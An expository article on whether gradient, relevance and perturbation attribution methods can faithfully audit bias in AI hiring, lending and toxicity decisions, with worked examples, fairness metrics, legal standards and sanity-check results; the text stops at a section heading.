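# Are attribution-based explanations faithful enough to audit bias in AI decisions?

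## What would an attribution have to show to count as evidence of bias?

Employers, lenders and courts use machine learning models to score how well an applicant fits a job, how likely a borrower is to repay, or how likely a defendant is to offend again. Online platforms use similar models to label comments as toxic. These outputs are value-laden, meaning that they allocate something to people or judge them or their acts. A modern model computes them from a very large set of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for an output directly from those numbers. Someone who suspects discrimination may therefore have the decision, and even the model, without knowing what the decision was based on.

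Attribution methods are meant to supply the grounds for a decision. An attribution gives each feature of an input (a word, a pixel, a table column) a score that is supposed to measure how much the feature contributed to one output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as distributing credit or blame for a prediction, and distinguishes it from explanation in the broader sense, which also covers rules, comparable cases and accounts of what would have changed the result. An investigator's main alternative is a behavioural audit, in which the auditor changes the input or compares groups of people and records the outputs without explaining the internals.

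### One rejected application

Suppose a company strips the names from CVs, scores each CV from 0 to 1, and interviews everyone at 0.50 or above. A woman applying for a software job scores 0.42 and receives a rejection. (The figures are hypothetical.)

An attribution method needs a baseline, a reference input to compare with the actual one. In this example, the baseline is an average past applicant, who scores 0.60. Many methods satisfy completeness, which means the attributions sum to the output minus the baseline output, here 0.42 − 0.60 = −0.18. A method might divide that total as follows.

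| Feature of the CV | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Fourteen-month gap in employment | −0.10 |
| The word "women's" in "captain of the women's chess club" | −0.06 |
| Three years of experience | −0.05 |
| Computer science degree | +0.03 |
| Sum | −0.18 |

Completeness fixes the total of the rows, but a single row may not match how the model's score would change if the word changed. The second row therefore doesn't show that the applicant would have scored 0.48 without the word. As Sarpong and Commey point out, most attribution methods compute quantities relative to a chosen reference, and these are causal effects only under further assumptions that researchers rarely state. The choice of reference also strongly affects the result. If the reference were a CV containing "women's", most methods would give the word a score of zero, because it would not differ from the reference, even though the model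 had not changed.

In a behavioural audit of the same decision, the auditor instead replaces "women's" with "men's", leaves the rest of the CV alone, and submits it again. This is a counterfactual swap, which changes only the signals of a protected characteristic (an attribute, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids or restricts discrimination). If the new score is 0.53, the auditor knows that the signal of sex decided this case, but not how. The rise of 0.11 does not contradict the −0.06 in the table, because the baseline for the attribution was an average applicant and the baseline for the swap was a man with the same CV. A broader audit would compare the shares of women and men whom the company interviews.

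### Whether, which and by what route

An investigator might want to know any of three things: whether the model uses a protected characteristic at all, which individual decisions the characteristic affected, and whether it entered directly or through proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about it.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, start from definitions that distinguish whether a decision process is biased from which of its decisions are. A decision is biased if it would change when only the person's protected feature changed, and a process is biased if it yields at least one such decision. One affected applicant is therefore enough to establish that the model uses the characteristic, but ruling this out requires covering every possible input. A biased process can also make decisions that are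 not biased under this definition. For example, a woman who scored 0.20 at the company above might gain 0.11 if only her recorded gender were changed, and still be rejected.

The route is harder to pin down. In the German credit data, Sonna and Grastien's running example, no applicant is a single woman borrowing to buy a car. A model that approves single people who want a car loan would therefore agree on every applicant in the data with one that approves single men who want a car loan, yet only the second is biased by the definition just given. Sonna and Grastien prove that such pairs exist whenever a proxy does, and they conclude that the definition is too narrow, since in practice the first model also favours only men. Comparing outcomes among real applicants cannot distinguish the two models, so an auditor would have to submit an applicant who does not occur in the data or inspect the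 models themselves.

Proxies are common, so deleting the protected column does little to rule out bias. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written from within the lender Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as features that can carry the same information. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties of proxies that are often conflated. Proxy capacity is the extent to which one can recover the protected characteristic from a feature, and proxy use is the extent to which the feature drives the model's predictions. In the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census, the category "Husband" contains 19,715 men and one woman, so it reveals sex almost perfectly, but a given model may not use it.

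An attribution is evidence only of which features a model used. From a large score on marital role, an auditor can conclude that the model relied on that column, but the auditor needs population data to show that the column reveals a person's sex. With images, it is difficult to establish even which features the model used. Weerts and colleagues observe that a saliency map, which marks the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive, may highlight a face without showing whether the prediction is sensitive to skin colour or to something else about the face.

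### What the law counts as discrimination

The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Your rights under the Equality Act 2010* describes direct discrimination as treating one person worse than another "because of" a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination, covered by section 19 of the UK's Equality Act 2010, is applying a neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The nearest US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

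Direct and indirect discrimination call for different evidence. Indirect discrimination concerns effects, so it is natural to start by comparing groups, and an attribution can at most help find the rule responsible. Direct discrimination concerns the reason for the treatment, and Weerts and colleagues argue that comparing groups is not enough to show it. The stakes are also higher, because in EU law a defendant can generally justify indirect but not direct discrimination. EU law also treats the use of criteria inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex, as direct discrimination. Courts require the criterion to have had a significant influence on the outcome, though not to have been the main cause, and they have not set a precise threshold for "significant".

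For a direct discrimination claim, then, an attribution would have to show that such a criterion contributed substantially to a worse result for this person. A counterfactual does not automatically meet that standard either. Weerts and colleagues cite a British case in which an employer dismissed a woman after her relationship with her manager broke down. She argued that she would have kept her job if she had been a man, but the tribunal held that the breakdown was the reason and her sex was only background. Still, a change in outcome when only the sensitive feature changes is a reasonable starting point. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, treats such a change as *prima facie* evidence, which leaves the defendant to prove that no discrimination occurred or that it was justified. The tool does not address proxies or indirect discrimination.

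US law is narrower about which reasons count as discrimination, since disparate treatment requires intent or an explicit classification. It is also less settled on proxies. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear legal test for variables that stand in for race. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that a 2026 rule removed the effects test from Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, but kept its ban on disparate treatment. Claims under that regulation now depend more on evidence about the reasons for a decision.

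### Measuring unequal treatment

Three group measures are common in this field. Here, $\hat{Y}=1$ means a positive prediction, $Y$ is the true label and $A=a$ means membership of group $a$.

- Selection rate: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$
- True positive rate: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a)$
- False positive rate: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=a)$

The gap between groups on any of these rates is a measure of disparity. In hiring, the true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the model selects. For a toxicity classifier, the false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, so a high rate burdens the group concerned. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the usual names for equality between groups: statistical parity for equal selection rates, equal opportunity for equal true positive rates, and equalized odds for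 equal true and false positive rates. The last two require the true label, which may not exist for applicants who were not hired.

None of these measures says anything about one person. For that, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, use individual unfairness, the size of the change in a prediction under counterfactual swaps. For a text $x$ that mentions group $g$ out of a set of groups $G$,

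$$IU(x) = \left| f_{\hat{y}}(x) - \frac{1}{|G \setminus \{g\}|} \sum_{g' \in G \setminus \{g\}} f_{\hat{y}}\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|$$

where $f_{\hat{y}}(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted label, and $x^{(g')}$ is the same text with the words for $g$ replaced by words for $g'$. Suppose a classifier labels a comment about Muslims toxic with probability 0.70. With "Christians" in their place the probability of that label is 0.40, and with "Jews" it is 0.60. The average of the swaps is 0.50, so individual unfairness is 0.20.

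Averaging the swaps can hide differences in treatment. If the swaps had yielded 0.90 and 0.50, their mean would be 0.70 and the measure would be zero, even though the model treats the three groups differently. Individual unfairness is also easy to confuse with individual fairness, an older idea that similar people should receive similar outcomes, which requires someone to define "similar" first. Individual unfairness avoids that difficulty by changing only the identity words, but it therefore misses any bias that operates through words the auditor left unchanged.

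### Faithful or merely plausible

All of this assumes that the attribution is true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

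A plausible but unfaithful explanation is most dangerous where the output is value-laden. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who is shown a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and suggest that this kind of explanation may be the worst case. They argue that human judgement cannot catch the error, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. There are also no known correct explanations to check against. Researchers have asked people to highlight the words that justify calling a post hateful, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes such highlights as possible "ground-truth explanations". It lists the test under plausibility, which is the right heading because the highlights record people's reasons for the label. If a classifier condemns a post because it mentions Muslims, an explanation that points to an insult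 instead will agree better with the human highlights and wrongly reassure the auditor. False alarms are also possible, because a score on the word "Muslims" may come from the attribution method and reflect nothing the model relies on.

An auditor can miss bias even when an attribution is faithful. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) had 350 participants judge loan applicants with the help of a model deliberately biased against women. For some participants the bias came through a gender column, and for others through a university column that included women's colleges. Some participants saw charts of each feature's contribution, which were faithful because they came directly from the weights of a logistic regression. The charts helped people notice the unfairness in the gender condition but had no significant effect in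 the university condition. In both conditions, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women. The participants did not know that university could serve as a proxy for gender. Once the researchers disclosed this link and the model's bias, participants with charts recognised the unfairness more often and accepted more women.

### Faithful to which question?

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, and propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this requirement is incomplete until someone specifies the explanation's claim and the comparisons that would test it. Without that, reasonable tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. For example, a CV might mention a women's chess club and a women's college, either of which is enough to produce a low score, and an attribution might single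 out the club. The attribution passes a test that keeps only the club, because the score stays low, but fails one that deletes only the club, because the college still keeps the score low. An auditor who wanted to know whether sex mattered would swap both the club and the college.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution's faithfulness relative to a family of interventions and a margin of error. For a bias audit, the obvious family is the counterfactual swap. To establish whether the model uses a characteristic, an attribution would only have to register an effect wherever some swap has one. Identifying the affected decisions is harder, because identity words would have to get higher scores where individual unfairness is greater. An attribution could do both and still not show how the characteristic affects decisions, if it could not divide the effect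 between the characteristic and the features correlated with it.

Wang and colleagues have evidence that general tests of faithfulness are a poor guide to the second of these tasks. On race-related comments classified by the language model BERT, they compared how well attribution methods did on a test that masks the top-scored words with how closely the methods' scores on identity words tracked individual unfairness. DecompX did best on masking, at 16.1 against 4.5 for raw attention weights (the weights with which the network mixes information between words). But its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40, against 0.62 for raw attention. Some methods did well on both measures, but there was no clear link between them. Wang and colleagues offer two reasons. Masking tests grade the scores of all the words, while the unfairness comparison concerns only a few of them. Masking also removes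 a word, while a swap replaces it with a word for another group. If a CV says "captain of the women's chess club", masking leaves "captain of the chess club" and a swap gives "captain of the men's chess club", which a model may score differently.

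## How do gradient and relevance methods assign their scores?

How closely an attribution can track the effect of a swap depends on how the method computes it. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to changes in the input. Relevance methods divide the output among the features by working backwards through the network. Fairness studies often compare both with occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which need only the model's outputs for altered inputs. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the output to explain, $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is its attribution.

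### Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, the gradient is the feature's coefficient, which is the same for every input. In a neural network, the gradient varies from one input to the next, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a local approximation of a coefficient. The software that trains networks already computes gradients, so one backward pass from output to input gives every feature's score.

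A coefficient is not yet a contribution. If a linear hiring model adds 0.02 for each year of experience, someone with five years gains 0.10, which is the coefficient multiplied by the value. Input times gradient applies the same product to a network:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if an image file encodes black as 0, the product can never highlight a black pixel, even when the classifier has correctly recognised a black ball. Similarly, if a lender's data codes sex as 1 for men and 0 for women, input times gradient gives that column a score of zero for every woman, however heavily the model relies on it.

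Gradients can also differ sharply between inputs that look identical to a person. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image by an imperceptible amount in small steps. The model classified every version correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated strongly along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input $n$ times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and takes the average:

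$$a_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

In SmoothGrad, noise of 10% to 20% of the range of input values worked well, and averaging more than 50 noisy copies of the input changed the maps little. With no ground truth available, SmoothGrad judged the maps by eye, looking for highlights that fell on the object and not on the background, which is a test of plausibility. The paper acknowledges that a noisy map might faithfully describe a network that does rely on scattered pixels, and in that case smoothing would hide something true.

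### When the output has levelled off

A more serious problem arises where the output no longer responds to a feature that has already had its effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose a hiring model deducts a penalty of $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $x$ is the number of gendered words in a CV. With no gendered words, the penalty is 1 − 1 = 0. With one, it is 1 − 0 = 1, and with two it is still 1, because ReLU(−1) is 0.

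At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, and input times gradient is 2 × 0 = 0. SmoothGrad gives only about 0.006, because with noise of standard deviation 0.4, about 0.6% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1. An auditor who took these scores to mean that gendered words made no difference would clear a model that had imposed the full penalty because of those words.

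Sundararajan and colleagues propose Integrated Gradients, which accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

If the baseline is a CV with no gendered words, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 along the first half and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5. The attribution is therefore (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole penalty.

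Both numbers are correct, but they measure different changes. The gradient measures the effect of a slight change to the CV as it stands, and a third gendered word would change nothing. Integrated Gradients measures the effect of having two such words instead of none. An auditor usually wants the second comparison, but it depends on the baseline as much as on the method. With a baseline of one gendered word, Integrated Gradients would also give 0.

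Software approximates the integral with an average over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the exact value, although a translation model took 100 to 1,000. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the output minus the baseline output, so if they do not, the auditor needs more points.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

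Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity of relevance and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the input. Its conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at every step:

$$\sum_j R_j^{(l)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l+1)}$$

Here $R_j^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in layer $l$, and layer $l+1$ is one step nearer the output. Conservation fixes the total for each layer but not how to divide it, so LRP also needs a redistribution rule. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, give this one for networks built with ReLU:

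$$R_j^{(l)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l+1)} \cdot \frac{c_{ji}}{\sum_k c_{ki}}, \qquad c_{ji} = \max(0, x_j) \cdot \max(0, w_{ji})$$

Neuron $j$ has activation $x_j$, and its connection to neuron $i$ has weight $w_{ji}$. The positive contribution $c_{ji}$ is the product of the two, or 0 if the product is negative. Each neuron's relevance goes to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their positive contributions. Suppose a neuron has relevance 0.5 and the products for its three inputs are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.3. The first input receives 0.3, the second 0.2 and the third nothing, so the total is still 0.5. If an auditor explained a hiring score with this rule, every word would have a relevance of zero or more, and the explanation would not show which words had lowered the score.

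Other rules, such as ε-LRP, keep the negative contributions. The ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. According to Sarpong and Commey, ε-LRP is equivalent to input times gradient in ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add to their weighted sums. In such a network, doubling the input doubles the output, so the output cannot level off between zero and the input. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline therefore gives the same scores too. The three methods give different scores in the example above because its formula contains two constants.

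LRP scores also depend on how engineers build the network. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that produce the same output for every input but receive different LRP scores. DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input, has the same defect. Gradients and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function the network computes, and so do SmoothGrad and SHAP, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). If a vendor rebuilt a model without changing any of its decisions, an auditor using LRP might therefore get a different explanation for each one.

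### Relevance in language models

Language models such as BERT are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. Each head computes an attention map, a table of weights that determines how much each token (a word or part of a word) draws on every other token. These weights are limited as attributions because they are the same whichever output one wants to explain, and they leave out much of what the layer computes.

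Chefer and colleagues give two reasons why LRP does not carry over directly to transformers. First, attention multiplies one set of activations by another, and ordinary propagation through such a product does not conserve total relevance. Second, skip connections add a layer's input to its output. Propagation through this sum conserves the total but can produce enormous scores that cancel. For example, if the input and output contribute 1,000 and −999 to an activation of 1, those numbers become their relevances. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two scores so that they stay bounded and the total stays the same.

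They then combine relevance with gradients. For a transformer with $B$ blocks, they compute

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+\Big], \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \cdot \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)}$$

Gradient-weighted attention relevance computes a matrix for each block and multiplies these matrices to get $C$. In the formula for each matrix, $\nabla A^{(b)}$ is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the attention map of block $b$, and $R^{(b)}$ is the map's relevance. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, the + discards negative products, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection, which lets each token keep its own information. The word scores are the row of $C$ for the special token that the model uses for classification.

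*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), a later paper by the same team, simplifies the method by replacing $R^{(b)}$ with the attention map itself, so it doesn't need LRP. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) applies the simpler version to a small transformer that chooses whom to save in traffic dilemmas, and rescales the scores to sum to 1. Each score is then only a share of the relevance in one dilemma, so a character who scores 0.2 in two dilemmas might have had a large effect on one decision and a tiny effect on the other.

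Researchers extended LRP to large language models in stages. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to rank attention heads but did not pass relevance back to the words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations that did assign relevance to words left out the blocks of ordinary neurons between attention layers. A more complete version has a rule for every type of layer and passes relevance through a neuron's nonlinear function unchanged.

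AttnLRP (2024) handles attention explicitly. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a closely related score by multiplying the input by a modified gradient, with the derivatives changed at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation steps, so one backward pass is enough. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the relevance rules to the elementary operations that training software records when it computes gradients, which makes the method less dependent on a particular architecture.

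### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion deletes or masks one feature and records the change:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Removing one feature at a time is easy to understand but can miss a saturated effect. In the hiring example, if the two gendered words are separate features, removing either one leaves the penalty at 1, so both score 0.

LIME makes many copies of the input with different features removed and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues object that these copies may not reach beyond a flat region. In the two-word example, each word gets a score between 0 and 0.5, depending on how much weight LIME gives to the copy with both words removed.

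SHAP estimates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For $d$ features that form a set $N$, it is

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. This is the average amount that a feature adds when the features arrive one at a time in random order. Whichever gendered word arrives first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each scores 0.5.

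With a baseline that contains neither word, Integrated Gradients would also give each word 0.5, but it does not always agree with the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, as when a lender goes by the weaker of two ratings. For ratings of 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both, Integrated Gradients credits the whole output of 1 to the first rating, while the Shapley value gives each rating 0.5. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

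Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. KernelSHAP samples the subsets and fits a regression like LIME's, with weights chosen so that using every subset would give the exact values. Someone also has to decide what replaces an absent feature, and this choice matters most when features are correlated.

### Weights or queries

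| Method | What the auditor needs | Signs of scores | Scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weights, one backward pass | Both | No fixed total |
| Input times gradient | Weights, one backward pass | Both | The output, in special cases |
| SmoothGrad | Weights, about 50 passes | Both | No fixed total |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights, often 20 to 300 passes | Both | Output minus baseline output |
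| LRP | Weights and a rule for each layer type | Depends on the rule | The output |
| Gradient-weighted attention relevance | Weights and attention maps | Positive only | No fixed total, unless rescaled |
| Occlusion | Queries, one per feature and one for the original | Both | No fixed total |
| LIME | Many queries | Both | No fixed total |
| KernelSHAP | Many queries | Both | Output minus baseline output |

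An outside auditor who can reach a vendor's model only through an interface can use only the methods in the last three rows. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, identifies the need for access to the model's internals as the main limitation of the method of Chefer and colleagues. But anyone who can send queries can also submit counterfactual swaps, so limited access is no reason to prefer occlusion or SHAP to a behavioural audit. Running time and computing power can matter too. Wang and colleagues found that most attribution methods needed little of either on BERT, but that Integrated Gradients, occlusion and KernelSHAP needed substantially more on large language models.

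### Compared with what?

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. For images, they suggest a black picture, although random noise would also qualify. For text, they set every word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, to zero, which no real CV would produce. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents the least important word possible. Other common baselines include the population average and a random sample of training data.

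The choice can decide whom an explanation blames. Suppose a model penalises a gap in employment only when the CV also contains the word "women's". Let $x_1$ be 1 if the word is present and $x_2$ be 1 if there is a gap, so that the penalty is $x_1 x_2$, a function that Sarpong and Commey use to show how much baselines matter. For a woman whose CV has both, Integrated Gradients gives these scores:

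| Baseline | "Women's" | Employment gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the word nor a gap | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The word but no gap | 0 | 1 |
| A gap but not the word | 1 | 0 |

An employer could report the second row and truthfully say that, compared with other women, the gap accounts for the whole penalty. The third row compares her with someone who has the same gap but whose CV lacks the word, which is closer to the comparison in a discrimination claim. Only one feature differs in that row so, by completeness, that feature's score must equal the change in output, which the auditor could have measured with two queries.

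### Which output?

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label and then converts the logits into probabilities. An auditor can explain either. With two labels, the probability $p$ of one label changes with the difference between the logits at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Gradients of the probability therefore shrink for every word when the model is confident, which is another form of saturation. This makes scores hard to compare between a borderline applicant and a clear rejection. Gradients of the logits avoid the saturation added by the conversion to probabilities.

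With a chatbot, the auditor must also choose which possible answer to explain. Wang and colleagues asked language models whether a sentence was toxic and told them to answer only yes or no. If a word adds 2 to the logits of both "Yes" and "No", it appears important in an explanation of "Yes" alone, even though it doesn't make "Yes" more likely relative to "No". Explaining the difference between the two logits gives the word a score of 0. This difference is normally the right target when auditing a yes-or-no decision.

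In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) offer two further targets: the whole distribution over possible next tokens and the model's confidence. Using a single token's logit as the target, they traced one LLaMA-3.2 model's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". Using confidence as the target could highlight other words in the same text, because a word can make a model more confident in its answer without favouring one political label over another.

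### From many numbers to one score per word

In a language model, gradients and most relevance methods first give a score to each dimension of a word's embedding, of which there are hundreds or thousands. The auditor has to reduce the scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ for one word to a single number. Wang and colleagues use two ways of doing so:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} s_k, \qquad \text{L2 norm} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{m} s_k^2}$$

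The mean keeps the sign, so it can indicate whether a word raised or lowered the output, but positive and negative scores cancel. The L2 norm is never negative and is large whenever some dimensions have large scores, whatever their sign.

Suppose a model has two embedding dimensions, the embedding of "women's" is (1, 1), that of "men's" is (2, 1), and the gradient of the hiring score is (0.3, −0.3). Input times gradient gives "women's" the scores 0.3 and −0.3. Their mean is 0, which correctly reflects that replacing the word's embedding with (0, 0) would not change the hiring score. But replacing "women's" with "men's" would raise the hiring score by about 0.3. The mean would not alert an auditor to this, but the L2 norm, 0.42, would. The norm can also give a false alarm. If the embedding of "men's" were (2, 2), the swap would not change the hiring score, but the norm would still be 0.42.

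Liu and colleagues prove that the L2 norm of the plain gradient measures the largest change in the output that a small shift of fixed size in a word's embedding could cause. But the effect of swapping one word for another depends on the direction from the first word's embedding to the second's, which neither the norm nor the mean takes into account.

Whether the signed mean or the L2 norm is more useful depends on the claim under investigation. Individual unfairness is an absolute value, so an attribution can track it without showing whether an identity word raised or lowered the prediction. According to Wang and colleagues, signed means did worse in their tests because each word's direction is hard to get right, a problem the L2 norm avoids. But a claim of direct discrimination requires the direction, because the applicant must have been treated worse, and the L2 norm for "women's" could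 be just as large if the word had helped her.

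## Do the scores depend on what the model has learned?

Attribution methods produce scores even for a network that has learned nothing. Suppose someone replaces a hiring model's trained weights with random numbers and runs the method again. If the word "women's" gets the same score as before, that score cannot be evidence of what the original model learned about sex, because the randomized model has learned nothing about sex.

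*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this reasoning into two tests, one that randomises a model's weights and one that randomises its training labels. Later work on the subject starts from this paper. The paper dealt with images, where researchers had often chosen attribution methods by how the maps looked. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces images much like some of those maps.

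### Random weights

Their simplest example is a linear function, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Suppose it scores CVs, where $x_1$ is years of experience and $x_2$ is 1 if the CV contains "women's". For a CV with five years of experience and the word, hypothetical weights might give these scores:

| | Trained: experience | Trained: "women's" | Random: experience | Random: "women's" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
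| Gradient (the weights) | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Input times gradient | 0.10 | −0.08 | −0.15 | 0.05 |

The gradient consists of the weights, so it changes when they do. Both input-times-gradient scores also switch sign, but an auditor who looked only at their size would rank experience first for both models. This agreement has little to do with what either model computes, because the CV has a 5 for experience and only a 1 for the word. If random weights come from a single normal distribution centred on zero, experience ranks first in about 87% of draws. Much of the later dispute is about this effect.

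Adebayo and colleagues randomised a neural network's weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they started with the output layer and re-initialised one more layer at each step until they reached the input, recomputing the attributions each time. In the other version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest as trained. They used Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

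They used four measures to compare the maps before and after. Two were Spearman rank correlations, one using signed scores and the other absolute values, which measure whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order. The other two, the structural similarity index (SSIM) and a correlation between histograms of gradients, compare visible structure such as outlines. Unrelated random maps generally scored close to 0 on all four.

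The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, a coarser map built from gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient sets negative values to zero whenever the backward pass crosses a ReLU, and its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. For example, on a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the maps from the trained and fully random versions were virtually indistinguishable. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

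For Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized if the scores kept their signs, but stayed high if absolute values were used. A person could still make out the photographed bird in the absolute scores after several blocks of the network had been randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, or by the input's difference from a baseline, so the image remains visible in the scores even when the gradient is noise.

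### Shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the same architecture until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. The network could do this only by memorising them, and its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation changed visibly but still highlighted most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and input times gradient changed mainly in sign, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake their maps for legitimate explanations.

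The equivalent test for hiring is to train a second model on the same CVs with the past decisions shuffled among them, so that "women's" is no longer associated with rejection. If the word scores −0.06 in both models, the score does not reflect a learned pattern of rejecting women. The comparison is imperfect because a network that memorises individual CVs may still use the word to tell them apart.

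### Discarded signs and black pixels

The dispute began before the main paper appeared. A workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018). They traced the result for their method on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

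One cause of the correlation was the use of absolute values. With signs kept, the correlation between the trained and the random network's scores fell to 0. The other cause was the inclusion of black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the weights. Two lists that share that many zeros and are otherwise positive correlate strongly even if the positive values are random. When Sundararajan and Taly dropped the black pixels but still ignored signs, the correlation levelled off at about 0.4. They got a similar correlation (0.424) by multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, so the remaining correlation did not reflect the trained weights.

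They cautioned that this does not show the method is trustworthy, only that the test had not shown otherwise. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* then reported results with and without the signs of the attributions, which a claim of direct discrimination needs anyway.

### What stays the same when the top layers are random

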